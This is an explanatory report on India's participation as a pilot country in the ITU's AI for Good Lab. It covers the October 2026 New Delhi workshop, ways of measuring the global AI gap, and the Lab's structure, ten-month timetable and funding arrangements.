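# India as a pilot country for the ITU's AI for Good Lab

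## What was announced in New Delhi in October 2026

On 9 October 2026, India's Department of Telecommunications (DoT) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, held a workshop in New Delhi on the AI for Good Lab. The Lab is an ITU programme for developing and emerging economies, and India is one of its ten pilot countries. It offers advice on AI policy, training in AI skills, and help with computing power, datasets, models and tools that public bodies, researchers and start-ups can share, which the ITU calls public AI infrastructure. Accounts of the workshop in India presented the country's participation as a way to narrow the AI gap, meaning differences between countries in their access to AI, use of it and ability to build it. They said this would benefit the whole Global South, a loose political term for the developing countries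 of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific.

### The organisations behind the workshop

The ITU is based in Geneva. European governments founded it in 1865 to get telegraph traffic across borders, and much of its work is still of that kind. It coordinates the use of radio spectrum and satellite orbits and writes technical standards for networks. Those standards become binding only when a government adopts them. The agency therefore works largely through meetings, persuasion and technical help, and a programme like the Lab depends a good deal on what the host country contributes.

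AI for Good is the ITU's platform for AI summits, standards and skills. According to the ITU (2026), it began in 2017 and has more than 50 UN agencies as organising partners. It is best known for its yearly summit in Geneva. The 2026 summit took place in the same week in July as a UN forum on the information society, and the two events together drew over 12,000 participants from 177 countries (ITU, *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push*, 2026). The ITU announced the Lab at the summit on 8 July (ITU, *AI ambition to action*).

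The Department of Telecommunications (DoT) licenses India's telecom operators and sets telecom policy. Its technical arm, the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), writes Indian telecom standards and has recently begun to write standards for AI. DoT is the natural partner for a telecommunications agency, but it is not in charge of AI. The IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme for AI computing, datasets, models and training, is under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. Most of what India could lend to the Lab therefore does not belong to DoT, the ITU's partner.

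The workshop took place on the third day of the India Mobile Congress, a yearly telecom trade show that its organisers bill as Asia's largest digital technology forum. According to MWC Barcelona's *Indian Minister for Communications Jyotiraditya M. Scindia Announces 10th Edition* (2026), the congress was scheduled for 7 to 10 October, with participants expected from more than 100 countries.

### The workshop of 9 October

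The workshop's full title was "AI for Good Lab Workshop: From Strategy to Impact". Jyotiraditya Scindia, India's communications minister, opened it. The most detailed account is *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026), a wire report published that evening by the Indian news agency IANS. It lists two senior officials among the participants but does not report what either said. They were Amit Agrawal, the secretary of DoT and its top civil servant, and Bilel Jamoussi, deputy to the director of the ITU's Telecommunication Standardization Bureau, which runs the agency's standards work. A government that wants to set up a Lab also sends its letter to that bureau.

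Scindia argued in his speech that skills, computing power, data, institutions and connectivity have to bridge the gap between ambition and impact in AI. He noted that nearly 2.2 billion people are still offline and, as Open Magazine's *Digital Divide Must Not Become an AI Divide* (2026) reported, warned against letting the gap in internet access that opened over the last twenty years become a gap in AI over the next twenty. India's answer, he said, is to build the core ingredients of AI as shared infrastructure that many people can use cheaply. In support, he cited figures on the IndiaAI Mission's stock of chips, India's standing in AI skills and the telecom fraud that government software has stopped.

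The Lab offers something for four of the five items on the minister's list, but not for connectivity. It has nothing for people without a network connection, whom he cited to explain why the matter is urgent. This limits what anyone can expect of the programme in the poorest pilot countries, though it is not a fault, since the programme was never meant to build networks.

The two organisers overlap more directly on standards. Scindia said TEC has developed national standards for the fairness and robustness of AI systems and for reporting incidents, and has set up a national working group to keep Indian standards in line with the ITU's. Because the ITU's main product is standards, it has an obvious interest in a large country that writes its own and wants them to match.

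IANS credited the sessions with two results. The first was "structured deliberation on defining a concrete roadmap" for how institutions will take part, which sectors should adopt AI first, and how countries of the Global South will share what they learn. This wording describes a discussion and does not establish that the participants finished a roadmap.

The second result is a shared understanding of what the AI for Good Sandbox must do in India. The Sandbox is the technical part of the Lab, where developers and officials can use computing power, datasets and tools to try an AI system before putting it to use. According to this account, participants agreed that the Sandbox should leave room for experiment and also check a system's fairness, robustness and safety before anyone deploys it widely. This is a sensible statement of purpose, but a specification would also include which tests a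 system has to pass, who runs them and what happens to a system that fails.

IANS did not name the priority sectors either, and neither organiser has confirmed a list. Health, agriculture and education are likely candidates. In July the ITU gave all three, along with mobility, as examples for the Lab as a whole, and Scindia said the test of AI was whether it helps a farmer decide, a doctor diagnose and a teacher reach a child.

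### What the two sides did not publish

IANS mentions no signed agreement, budget or timetable, and it quotes only the minister. Odisha Diary's *Union Minister Shri Jyotiraditya M. Scindia Inaugurates AI for Good Lab Workshop* (2026), which appeared a day later and looks like a reprint of the ministry's release, describes the workshop as a landmark event. Most public information about the sessions therefore comes from their hosts. No follow-up from November or early December has been found, but this is weak evidence because ministries sometimes post such documents late and without notice.

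Under the ITU's *AI for Good Lab Concept Note* (2026), a government joins by sending a formal letter, naming a contact person, and confirming both a budget and a voluntary contribution to the ITU. The ITU announces the collaboration once the country has confirmed its contribution. The IANS report describes none of these steps for India.

India may have settled the formalities earlier and in private, which would be unremarkable for a country that regularly works with the ITU. Or it may not yet have joined the Lab in the concept note's sense, and "pilot country" may refer only to Sandbox work from before the Lab existed. The ITU's July press release gives some support to the second explanation. It describes a Lab that builds on Sandbox activities in ten pilot countries, including India, so India already had the label three months before the minister spoke at the workshop. The IANS headline,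 in which India "partners as pilot country", makes the step sound newer than it was.

In the concept note's ten-month plan, the second and third months are for deciding which national projects will use the Sandbox and what those projects need. The talks in New Delhi seem to fit that stage. The ITU allocates computing power and datasets in the third month, training comes next, and a public showcase follows in the ninth. If India is on this schedule, the first results would come around the middle of 2027, but nobody has said that it is.

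IANS also wrote that India brings its model of shared computing, open datasets and digital public infrastructure (shared digital systems, such as identity and payments, on which other services are built) "to lead cross-regional learning and technical collaboration across the Global South". The ITU's July announcements gave India no such role and listed it only as one of ten countries. India may well be the best equipped of the ten to lead, with the possible exception of the United Arab Emirates, but so far leadership is India's description of its own part, and the other nine countries have not published a request for it to lead.

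### Earlier cooperation between India and the ITU

The workshop followed two years of joint events. In October 2024 New Delhi hosted the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly, where ITU members meet every four years to set the programme for the agency's standards work. The first AI for Good Impact India, a national offshoot of the Geneva summit, took place the same month. DoT and the ITU also signed a letter of intent on digital twins, which are computer models of real things, such as a city's roads or a phone network, that planners can use to test a change before they build it. A letter of intent normally commits neither side to spend anything. The idea is close to that of the Sandbox, in that changes are tested first on a copy, where mistakes do less harm.

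In May 2025 the ITU's area office in New Delhi and a DoT training academy ran a four-day workshop on AI standards for telecommunications. According to MEA Tech Watch's *Four-Day Workshop on AI Standards for Telecom & ICTs Kicks Off* (2025), the participants came from India, Bangladesh, Bhutan, Nepal, Sri Lanka and the Maldives. The workshop may be the best precedent for what India now says it will do, because it brought people from smaller neighbours to India for technical training under the ITU's name. One of those neighbours, Nepal, is now a pilot country too. But the workshop offered only four days of teaching about standards, which is much less ambitious than sharing computers or models.

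The second AI for Good Impact India was held on 10 October 2025, at that year's India Mobile Congress. Neeraj Mittal, then the telecom secretary, opened it with Jamoussi, according to News On AIR's *DoT, ITU Highlight Responsible AI Innovation, Governance, and Global Cooperation* (2025). IANS's *India hosts ITU’s ‘AI for Good Summit’ at IMC 2025* (2025) gives its stated aim as applying AI to national priorities such as healthcare. DoT and the ITU also held a robotics contest for young people at the congress, described in ITU's *AI for Good stories*, and Jamoussi helped to open the contest. Robotics contests like this are now on the Lab's list of skills activities, so India had tried one part of the programme before it was named.

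In February 2026 the ITU returned to India for the India AI Impact Summit, a large international meeting hosted by the Indian government. The ITU's programme there, described in its *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), covered AI standards, skills and solutions, national AI capacity, and the 2.2 billion people who are offline, a figure Scindia also used in October.

This history makes the partnership credible as a relationship. The same offices, and in Jamoussi's case the same official, have been involved repeatedly, and that continuity helps in work that moves through committees. But nearly everything on the list is a meeting, a course or a contest. The Sandbox would be different because people have to keep a technical facility running after the events end. In July the ITU named India's existing Sandbox activity without describing it, so the record of joint events provides little evidence of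 whether the two sides can run such a facility.

### A dispute over who speaks at AI for Good

AI for Good, the platform the Lab is named after, has critics, and the best-documented complaint concerns its Geneva summit of July 2025. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, was due to give a keynote there on technosolutionism, the habit of treating social problems as if technology could fix them. In Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, she recounts that organisers told her two hours before the talk to change it heavily or hold a fireside chat without slides. She had submitted her abstract more than a month earlier and her slides a week earlier.

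Birhane and the organisers then spent an hour bargaining over her slides one by one. She removed mentions of Gaza, Palestine and Israel and changed "genocide" to "war crimes". She also dropped a slide that accused Meta of illegally torrenting data, she told the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in an interview (Goudarzi, 2025, *AI for good, with caveats*). She refused to drop a slide that read "No AI for War Crimes" and carried the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. The organisers suggested adding hundreds of other logos so that it would not single out those five. They then told her to withdraw but changed their minds about ten minutes later, and she gave the talk with the slide included.

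In a brief reply, the ITU told Coda Story, an online magazine, that all speakers are "welcome to share their personal viewpoints about the role of technology in society". Coda Story noted that the agency did not deny having demanded the cuts, and Birhane said she received no apology. She is the only source for the details of the negotiation. However, she has published both the original and the altered slides, and the ITU had ample opportunity to dispute her account, so it is reasonable to accept that the organisers asked for the changes.

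It is less clear why they asked. Microsoft was the summit's top sponsor that year and Cisco was a partner, according to a list from the ITU, so two of the five logos belonged to companies that supported the event. No evidence has emerged that either company requested anything, and a UN agency has its own reasons to worry about the word "genocide" being used on its stage. Birhane's broader point does not depend on the motive. She counted 82 speakers on the summit's main stage and found that 37 came from industry, five from universities and three from civil society organisations. She argued that this mix lets companies that sell AI define what "good" means.

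Civil society groups made a similar complaint in July 2026, the month the Lab began. In an open letter, ECNL's *Calling for meaningful civil society participation*, they asked the ITU for a role in its new AI for Good Global Commission and argued that governments and industry should not shape AI governance alone. They also praised the ITU's past record of bringing different groups together.

None of this concerns the Lab directly, but the question of who takes part also applies to the Lab. IANS listed the New Delhi workshop's participants as officials, researchers, innovators, industry leaders and policy experts. The list did not include groups representing the farmers, patients and pupils in the minister's examples, even though the workshop was partly about how to judge whether an AI system treats people fairly.

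## The AI gap between countries and how it is measured

The term "AI gap" can refer to differences between countries in internet access, use of AI, the computing power and data needed to adapt it, or the expertise to build AI systems and judge whether they work. Shortages in these four areas often occur together, but each has a different remedy, so the AI gap is best defined to include them all.

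Adapting AI means changing a model that somebody else made to suit a local purpose. Open-weight models allow this because their developers publish the trained parameters for others to run and alter. For example, researchers in Tokyo trained Meta's Llama model further on Japanese text and released the result as Swallow. This takes far less computing power than building a model from scratch, but it still takes some, and a great deal of Japanese text. Checking AI means testing whether a system is accurate, fair and safe for the people it will affect. It takes some of the same scarce experts as building AI, but a country can do it without building any AI itself, much as many countries test medicines they import.

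The older term "digital divide" refers to differences in internet access, devices and basic skills, which are only the first part of the AI gap. New internet users join much the same network as everyone else, but AI comes mostly from a few companies, works better in some languages than in others, and runs in data centres that may be on another continent. Because a cheap phone is enough to use a chatbot, a country can have millions of AI users but almost no AI capacity of its own.

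### Being online

In October, Scindia said nearly 2.2 billion people were offline, which was the ITU's latest estimate at the time. *Facts and Figures 2026* (ITU, 2026), released on 3 November, put the number at 2 billion, with 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, online. Only about half of the drop is a year's progress, and the rest comes from the ITU lowering its 2025 estimate to 2.1 billion. The ITU bases these figures largely on national household surveys and uses models to estimate them for countries without a recent survey.

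In high-income countries 93% of people use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries. Most people who are offline live within reach of a signal, since 97% of the world's population has at least 3G coverage. At least a fifth of humanity could in principle connect but does not. One likely reason is price, as a basic mobile data plan in the least developed countries costs a median of 6.1% of average national income per person, three times the usual target of 2%. Another likely reason is that only 57% of people aged ten and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone.

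### Using AI

The most detailed figures on AI use come from Microsoft. In *Measuring AI Diffusion*, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain how they estimate the share of each country's working-age population that uses AI tools. They take anonymised usage data from Microsoft's products and adjust it for differences in access to devices, including phones. They work at Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, a research group separate from the ITU's programme of the same name.

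Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) applies this method to people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot, during the period. These are some of its results:

| Economy | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 70.1% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 63.4% |
| United States | 26.3% | 31.3% |
| Costa Rica | 25.1% | 28.5% |
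| Japan | 16.7% | 22.5% |
| World | 15.1% | 17.8% |
| India | 14.2% | 17.6% |
| China | 15.4% | 16.4% |
| Nepal | 12.3% | 14.2% |
| Nigeria | 8.7% | 10.1% |
| Bangladesh | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Cambodia | 4.6% | 5.7% |

Microsoft has since published figures for the second quarter of 2026. *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives an AI adoption rate among working-age people of 18.8% worldwide, 28.8% in the Global North (the richer countries) and 16.2% in the Global South.

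Microsoft describes the divide between North and South as widening, and it did grow in percentage points, from 9.8 in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 in the second quarter of 2026. But the North's rate was about 1.75 times the South's at the start and 1.78 times at the end, so the two grew at nearly the same pace proportionally. The two measures differ more for Cambodia, which has the lowest rate of any economy on Microsoft's list and one of the fifteen fastest growth rates. It is falling further behind the world average in percentage points but catching up proportionally, so a minister or a company could quote whichever measure suits them.

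Internet access explains part of the difference in AI use between North and South. Microsoft puts access at 90.1% in the North and 65.7% in the South. Dividing AI use by access suggests that roughly 31% of internet users in the North and 23% in the South use AI, which cuts the gap from about 12 points to 7. Digital skills probably account for some of the rest, since Microsoft puts them at 70.1% in the North and 48.2% in the South.

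These estimates have serious weaknesses, and they are least reliable for some of the poorest countries. Nigeria, Ghana, Niger and nine other West African countries have exactly the same value in every period, so Microsoft has evidently given them all one regional estimate, and the figures can't be used to compare them with each other. The method also uses internet access as an input, so a poorly connected country gets a low score partly because of how the score is calculated. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) says that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China, so China's place below India in the table may not be real. The measure also counts someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who works with one all day. The figures are still good enough to show large differences, such as the one between Singapore and Bangladesh.

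### Computing power, data and languages

The ITU's usual figure on computing power is the number of countries with data centres specialised for AI. Seizo Onoe, who heads the ITU's standards bureau, where Jamoussi is deputy, put it at just 32 in *AI for Good 2026*, written after the July summit. He gave no source or date, but researchers at Oxford University reached the same number in 2025 by looking at where large cloud companies rent out AI chips. If the figure is theirs, it dates from late 2024 or early 2025. Companies have built many data centres since, so the current number is probably higher.

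Even an up-to-date count would be a crude measure. A country with one modest facility would count the same as the United States, and a data centre may belong to a foreign company and serve customers elsewhere. More informatively, Onoe also said that developing countries other than China have half of the world's internet users but less than 10% of its data-centre capacity. They therefore have less than a ninth as much capacity per internet user as the rest of the world. However, this comparison covers all data centres, most of which were not built for AI.

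Data is harder to measure. Onoe noted that 90% of Africa's data is stored on other continents, but location matters less for adapting AI than whether local researchers may use the data and whether it exists in the right language. There seems to be no good international count of such data. The closest substitute is to test how well existing models handle different languages.

Microsoft compares how well models perform across languages using a benchmark called MMMLU, which consists of the same exam-style questions in 14 languages: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish, Swahili and Yoruba. Scores in these languages have risen. On an earlier test of the same type, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 70% in English and 50% in Japanese. On a harder version in 2025, GPT-5 scored 85% in English and 87% in Japanese.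 AI use in Japan rose by about a third between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, and Microsoft attributes part of that rise to the models' better Japanese. The timing fits, but new government policies also took effect in the same period.

Japanese is a favourable case because it has a vast body of published text and a rich home market. The benchmark covers two of the 22 languages listed in India's constitution, Hindi and Bengali, and does not cover Nepali. Its questions were first written in English, so a model can score well in Yoruba even if it answers questions about Nigeria poorly. A health ministry can therefore learn little from high scores about whether a chatbot will understand a farmer who describes an illness in a local dialect.

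### Building and checking AI

Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) introduced separate indices for AI use, infrastructure and the most advanced models. Separating them is sensible because companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models, yet neither country is near the top in use. But an index of advanced models does not cover a team that builds a small model for crop disease, even though such a model may be more useful to a developing country than a weak imitation of a leading chatbot.

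No comparable index measures countries' ability to check AI. One rough indicator is which governments have set up a body to test advanced systems. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union founded an international network of such bodies, and Kenya was the only African member. Microsoft puts AI use in Kenya at 8.7%, about half the world average, so a country can take part in checking AI long before most of its people use it. Membership does not show how much testing a country can do.

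### Three difficult cases

India's position in AI use depends on the measure. Its rate of use, 17.6%, is just below the world average, but with roughly a billion people of working age, India has more than 170 million users, over twice as many as the United States. Neither figure shows the large differences within the country, which has one of the world's largest populations of software developers and several hundred million people offline. A developer in Bengaluru may have more in common with one in Singapore than with a villager in Bihar who has no phone. A national programme could raise India's standing among countries without helping that villager.

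The United Arab Emirates, also a pilot country, had the highest rate of AI use in the world in the second quarter of 2026, at 73.3%, according to the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์ (2026). Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* credits early investment in digital infrastructure, skills and government use of AI. The country has also released its own open-weight models, called Falcon, though like most countries it depends on advanced chips designed in the United States. By the four-part definition, it therefore has a smaller gap to close than almost any developing country. Some UN statistics still class it as a developing economy despite its wealth, which may explain how it fits a programme for such economies. It may be more useful to the Lab as a test site, or as a source of money and computing power, than as a recipient of help.

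In other countries, many people use foreign chatbots but nobody builds a major model. Costa Rica is close to this. Its rate of use is 28.5%, well above Japan's 22.5%, but it has no industry comparable to the Japanese universities and companies that train and adapt models. It therefore ranks above Japan by use but below it by capacity to build. Costa Ricans may still benefit a good deal from AI, but they have less protection if a foreign company raises its prices, withdraws a product or trains a model that gives poor advice about Costa Rican law, because few people in the country could replace the model or measure the fault.

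### Which gap matters most

ITU officials tend to put connectivity first, as one would expect from a telecommunications agency. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, its secretary-general, said in November that being offline in the age of AI means "being shut out of countless opportunities". Onoe argued that the divides that existed before AI need attention, and suggested that investing in broadband and data centres could be the cheapest route to AI capacity for many countries. The numbers support this priority for the poorest countries, where two thirds of people are offline and so cannot use AI directly, however good the models are.

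Microsoft also stresses electricity, connectivity and skills, and in 2025 it estimated that nearly four billion people lacked the basics needed to take part in the AI economy. That is about twice the number offline, presumably because it also includes people who have a connection but lack the skills to use it. Microsoft is less keen on the idea that each country needs its own AI industry. In Euronews' *How Microsoft believes AI sovereignty can bridge the global divide* (2026), its AI responsibility chief argued that "AI sovereignty doesn't mean doing it alone". Microsoft sells cloud computing and AI to governments, so it has a commercial reason to prefer a definition of the gap that more countries can close by buying its services.

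Supporters of local AI capacity want to avoid dependence on other countries. A country that only rents AI has little say over its price, availability or built-in values, and the profits go abroad. Governments that take this view want computing power and models under national control, and Scindia's call for shared infrastructure in India reflects the same concern. The main objection is that leading models are very expensive to train, and a small country that tries to build one may end up with a worse model than it could have downloaded for free.

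As a compromise, Onoe wrote that no country can build the whole chain of chips, models, data and applications alone, but countries can keep the freedom to choose whom they buy from and on what terms. This seems the most realistic aim for most countries. It makes adapting and checking AI more urgent than building a rival to the leading models, because a government that cannot test competing products has little real choice between them. The available statistics are worst at measuring progress in adapting and checking AI. For example, Microsoft's figures on AI use would not change if a health ministry learned to reject faulty diagnostic software.

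## What the AI for Good Lab is and what a pilot country takes on

The AI for Good Lab can do more to help countries adapt and check AI than to close the other parts of the AI gap, although its stated aims are wider. In its concept note, the ITU set four objectives for emerging economies: assess their readiness for AI and the gaps in their policies, apply AI to problems in fields such as health and agriculture, build a local community of AI developers, and reduce the shortage of AI skills. In practice, the ITU wants a country to be able to test AI systems under local conditions before anyone relies on them, and to end up with public datasets and adapted open-weight models that its ministries, universities and start-ups can reuse cheaply.

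The AI for Good Lab is a programme in which a government and the ITU agree to run courses, contests and technical trials together for about ten months. The joining procedure does not require a building, though a country may buy equipment or set aside premises. At the launch, the ITU wrote of setting up local and regional hubs.

### A bundle of existing projects

The ITU divides the Lab's work into three pillars and places its own AI projects under each. The AI readiness and policy pillar covers an assessment of a country's strengths and gaps, policy advice, and training in how to use the assessment.

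AI skills development has the longest list of projects. It includes a catalogue of courses from the AI Skills Coalition (the ITU's training partnership), hackathons, classes for policymakers, robotics contests for secondary schools, and competitions in which students and professionals build machine-learning models. It also includes the Innovation Factory, a year-round contest for AI start-ups. The ITU said in a press release of 28 July that over 200 start-ups from 88 countries had taken part in the contest.

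Public AI infrastructure consists of the Sandbox, together with datasets, models and applications for particular sectors.

Almost all of this existed before the Lab. In March, the secretary-general sent the ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) to the ITU Council, the group of member states that oversees the agency between its main conferences. The report already covers the Sandbox, the readiness work, the Skills Coalition, the Innovation Factory and the competitions, but does not mention a Lab. According to the report, the secretariat listed more than 100 AI activities across the agency during 2025 and judged whether to expand, keep or close each one. Judging from the timing, the Lab looks like a product of that review.

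Bundling the projects has some value, because a telecom ministry in Lusaka or Kathmandu would otherwise have to find each one separately and deal with different staff for each. It also makes sense to choose courses and computing resources after studying what a country lacks. But bundling adds no money or computing power, so the July launch did not by itself expand what the ITU offers.

The computing power seems to be meant for learning and trials. The concept note places the Lab "mainly under the Skills and Capacity pillar" of AI for Good, and the March report also puts the Sandbox under skills. A government that wanted to run a chatbot for millions of farmers would still need to find the computing power elsewhere.

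Countries also choose which components they want, so one country's Lab could be mostly a Sandbox for health researchers and another's could be mostly school robotics. In the first month, the ITU and each country's government are supposed to write a concept note that lists the chosen components, technical partners, budget and milestones. Until that note is public, outsiders will know little about what the country's Lab includes.

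The concept note is inconsistent about who takes part. The ITU describes the Lab as bringing together governments, universities, industry, start-ups and civil society. However, civil society groups are missing from its list of main beneficiaries (researchers, students, start-ups, ministries, regulators and public agencies) and from the planned workshops with local stakeholders. A country could invite these groups itself, but the ITU's template does not include that step.

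### Other bodies with similar names

According to the ITU, UN agencies reported 729 AI projects in 2025, up from 406 a year earlier, and several have similar names. The Lab is most easily confused with Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, the company research group that produced the estimates of AI use discussed above. Microsoft's lab is not a UN project, and countries do not join it.

The UN's AI Governance for Humanity Lab, which works on how to govern AI, is separate from the ITU's AI for Good Lab. The ITU's Lab comes close to governance in its policy advice, but most of its work is training and technical help. The ITU also helps run two UN governance processes, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the International Scientific Panel on AI, but neither is part of the ITU's Lab.

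The AI for Good Global Commission, which is also new, belongs to the ITU. Civil society groups asked for a role in it in July. A country does not get a seat on the commission by taking part in the Lab, and membership would not bring it any courses or computing power.

### How a country joins

A government sends its formal letter to the standards bureau through the office that normally handles its relations with the ITU. The contact person it names, called the focal point, coordinates the project with the ITU. The ITU then replies with the activities it proposes for each phase and a list of what the country has to supply, including project staff, a steering committee, events to organise, and an estimate of the voluntary contribution.

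The concept note does not specify who should sit on the steering committee. In India this choice would matter, because a committee of only telecom officials would have no authority over the IndiaAI Mission's computing power and datasets.

In UN budgeting, a "voluntary contribution" is money that a member pays on top of its regular dues. For the Lab, it is voluntary only in that no country has to apply. A pilot country must commit to the contribution in the second month, before the ITU announces the collaboration.

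The concept note is unclear about the order of these steps. In one passage, the ITU estimates the cost after the government sends its letter, but in the timetable the letter already confirms the budget. Presumably there are two rounds, an expression of interest and then a commitment. It is also unclear whether the ITU waits for the money or only for a promise of it. Either way, a formal announcement from the ITU would be good evidence that a government had committed funds.

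### The ten-month plan

The ITU groups the work into four phases: gathering information, setting up the components, running the projects and showing the results. The phases overlap, as these steps from the plan show.

| Month | Phase | Step | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information | Explain the components and draft the country's own concept note | ITU |
| 2 | Information | Send the formal letter and confirm the money | Country |
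| 2 | Information | Announce the collaboration | ITU |
| 2 | Information | Hold workshops with local regulators, innovators and researchers | ITU |
| 2–3 | Information | Hold an online launch workshop | Country |
| 2–3 | Information | Write proposals for Sandbox projects | Country, with ITU support |
| 3 | Set-up | Allocate computing power, datasets and tools | ITU |
| 3–4 | Set-up | Train trainers, project owners and Sandbox users | Both |
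| 4–5 | Set-up | Organise machine-learning competitions | Country, with ITU support |
| 4–6 | Set-up | Open local chapters for start-ups and youth robotics | Country, with ITU support |
| 5–7 | Operation | Meet every two weeks to check progress | ITU |
| 5–9 | Operation | Carry out the projects | Both |
| 9 | Showcase | Present the results | Country |
| 10 | Showcase | Discuss an extension for the following year | ITU |

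A ministry has about two months to learn what the Lab is, pick components, find a budget and commit it in writing, which is very quick for a government. In many countries an unplanned expense would have to wait for the next budget year. The plan probably fits a country that has done most of its negotiating before month 1.

The plan also sets aside no time for a national readiness assessment, which the rest of the concept note treats as essential. The ITU wants this assessment to guide the choice of training and infrastructure. The timetable does include 12 hours of training based on the ITU's readiness report, but this takes place in months 3 and 4, when the ITU is already handing out computing power. Unless a country completes its assessment beforehand, it will choose its projects before it has a systematic account of what it lacks.

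Supervision also stops early, because the fortnightly meetings run from month 5 to month 7 but the projects continue to month 9. Teams often find out in the last two months of a technical project that their data is worse than they thought or that the intended users do not want the product, so this is an odd time for the meetings to end. The focal point and the ITU could carry on meeting after month 7.

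For the showcase, the ITU suggests presenting new datasets, open-source AI tools, hackathon winners, start-ups, training programmes and an analysis of which standards the country has adopted. Most of these are outputs that a team can count. They would not show whether a clinic made fewer mistakes or a farmer lost less of a crop, and nine months is usually too short to find out. The talks in month 10 concern a plan for the next year, so the ITU expects some projects to last longer. The ITU has not explained what happens to a project's computing power if there is no extension.

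### Who pays

The pilot country pays for most of the Lab's work. According to the ITU, the host government covers the cost of events, including room hire, interpretation, and coffee and lunch breaks. It also pays for ITU officials' travel to those events, the time they spend on the project, and any equipment the Lab needs. In return, the ITU "will help to provide the compute credits". The arrangement is more like hiring a specialist consultancy than receiving aid, and a rich country can afford it more easily than a poor one.

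The ITU has not published a price, but its accounts allow a rough estimate. The ITU's *Report on voluntary contributions and sponsorships received in 2025* (2026) lists the cash that governments, companies and other bodies gave the agency beyond regular dues. China, France, Germany and the United Kingdom each paid between 144,000 and 156,000 Swiss francs for a junior professional officer, an early-career official whose post a government funds. If that pays for a year's work, and one such officer spends a fifth of their time on a country's Lab for ten months, the staff cost would be roughly 25,000 francs. Travel, events, equipment and more senior staff's time would add to this.

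Small AI projects with the ITU can cost more than that. In 2025, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization gave 61,500 francs for an open-source AI service for farmers that the two agencies are developing in Lesotho. Poor countries sometimes find such sums for digital projects. Guinea-Bissau paid about 50,000 francs and Guinea about 243,000. The stated purpose of Guinea-Bissau's payment includes the acronym of a World Bank programme, so the money may ultimately have come from an international lender.

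Another government can also pay. In 2025 Japan funded workshops on AI technology and standards in India, Malaysia, Bhutan and Cambodia, which trained 253 people from 16 countries, according to the ITU. The four-day course that India hosted for its neighbours that May was very probably one of them. If so, Japan paid for the best precedent for India's regional role, and India provided the premises. This arrangement could also work for the Lab, but it makes the course weaker evidence that India will pay to train people from other countries.

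The summit has attracted much more money. The entries in the ITU's list add up to about 2.6 million francs in sponsorship for the 2025 AI for Good summit. No entry for that year mentions the Sandbox, although the ITU was already promoting it. The largest AI item outside the summit was 786,136 francs from Google for school training in AI and robotics. Donors evidently like funding conferences and school training. They may be less keen to pay for a shared technical facility that needs maintenance, or the ITU may not have asked them to.

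### Where the computing power comes from

A compute credit is a prepaid allowance for computing time, usually on a cloud company's machines. The concept note does not name the company that provides the Lab's credits or give their value or expiry date. It refers only to helping to provide credits, which could mean anything from handing over an account to introducing a ministry to a donor.

Cloud companies are the most likely source of the Lab's computing credits. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all gave the ITU cash in 2025. Amazon's cloud business paid 75,000 francs towards the summit, and Amazon gave another 100,000 to an ITU coalition on connectivity. These payments do not show who supplied the credits, because the ITU's list covers only cash and would not include a gift of computing time. The ITU's launch documents do not link any of the three companies to the credits.

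The source of the credits matters because when they run out, a team that has built its system around one company's cloud may have to choose between paying that company's normal prices and rebuilding the system elsewhere. This would leave the country with less freedom to choose its suppliers, a freedom Onoe recommended. A country can reduce the risk by using open-weight models and ordinary open-source tools, which the ITU encourages, and by keeping copies of its data.

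A high-end AI chip rents for a few dollars an hour, so a $10,000 credit would buy a few thousand hours. A university group could use that to adapt a small language model several times, but not to train a large one from scratch. A popular public service would soon use up the credit.

At the launch, the ITU also promised that projects within countries would "develop local compute infrastructure". Credits for a foreign cloud do not provide local infrastructure. The host country is responsible for equipment costs, so it would have to buy the machines and then pay for electricity, cooling and repairs. India already has a large public stock of chips, so it could skip the purchase, but most of the other pilot countries probably could not.

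### What "pilot country" means

The concept note does not use or define the term "pilot country". In its July launch article, the ITU wrote only that the Lab was building on Sandbox initiatives with ten countries and the African Telecommunications Union, a regional body for the continent's telecom authorities. The ITU used the phrase "ten pilot countries" in its press release later that month, again in a sentence about Sandbox activities.

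The ten pilot countries appear to have tried out the Sandbox, and the ITU appears to be using what it learned there to offer a larger programme. The "pilot" label therefore seems to describe earlier work. Being called a pilot does not mean that a country has written the formal letter, paid a contribution or agreed to a ten-month plan, and pilots have no published duties or privileges. A country outside the ten could also apply for a Lab and, if it paid promptly, might have one running before some of the pilots do.

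India's Sandbox activity must have begun before the July listing, so India may have moved from trying the Sandbox to planning a Lab at the New Delhi workshop. Neither India nor the ITU has published the documents that would confirm this.

### India's place on the ITU's timetable

The workshop of 9 October discussed what the Sandbox must do. It also matches the plan's month-2 meetings with local innovators and researchers, since IANS reported that such people attended. The plan then calls for project proposals, each with a target and a timeline, but none from India is public.

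India's concept note and other paperwork from the first two months are not public either, but governments seldom publish such documents. The lack of an announcement from the ITU is stronger evidence that India has not joined and paid, because the agency has good reason to publicise a large country that has.

If October was month 2, early December is month 4. By now the ITU should have allocated computing power, and training for project owners and Sandbox users should be under way. Nothing made public so far shows that either has happened. India may be running late, working without publicity, or using an arrangement that does not follow the template. India has its own chips and its own standards body, so it needs the ITU's standard package less than most countries do.

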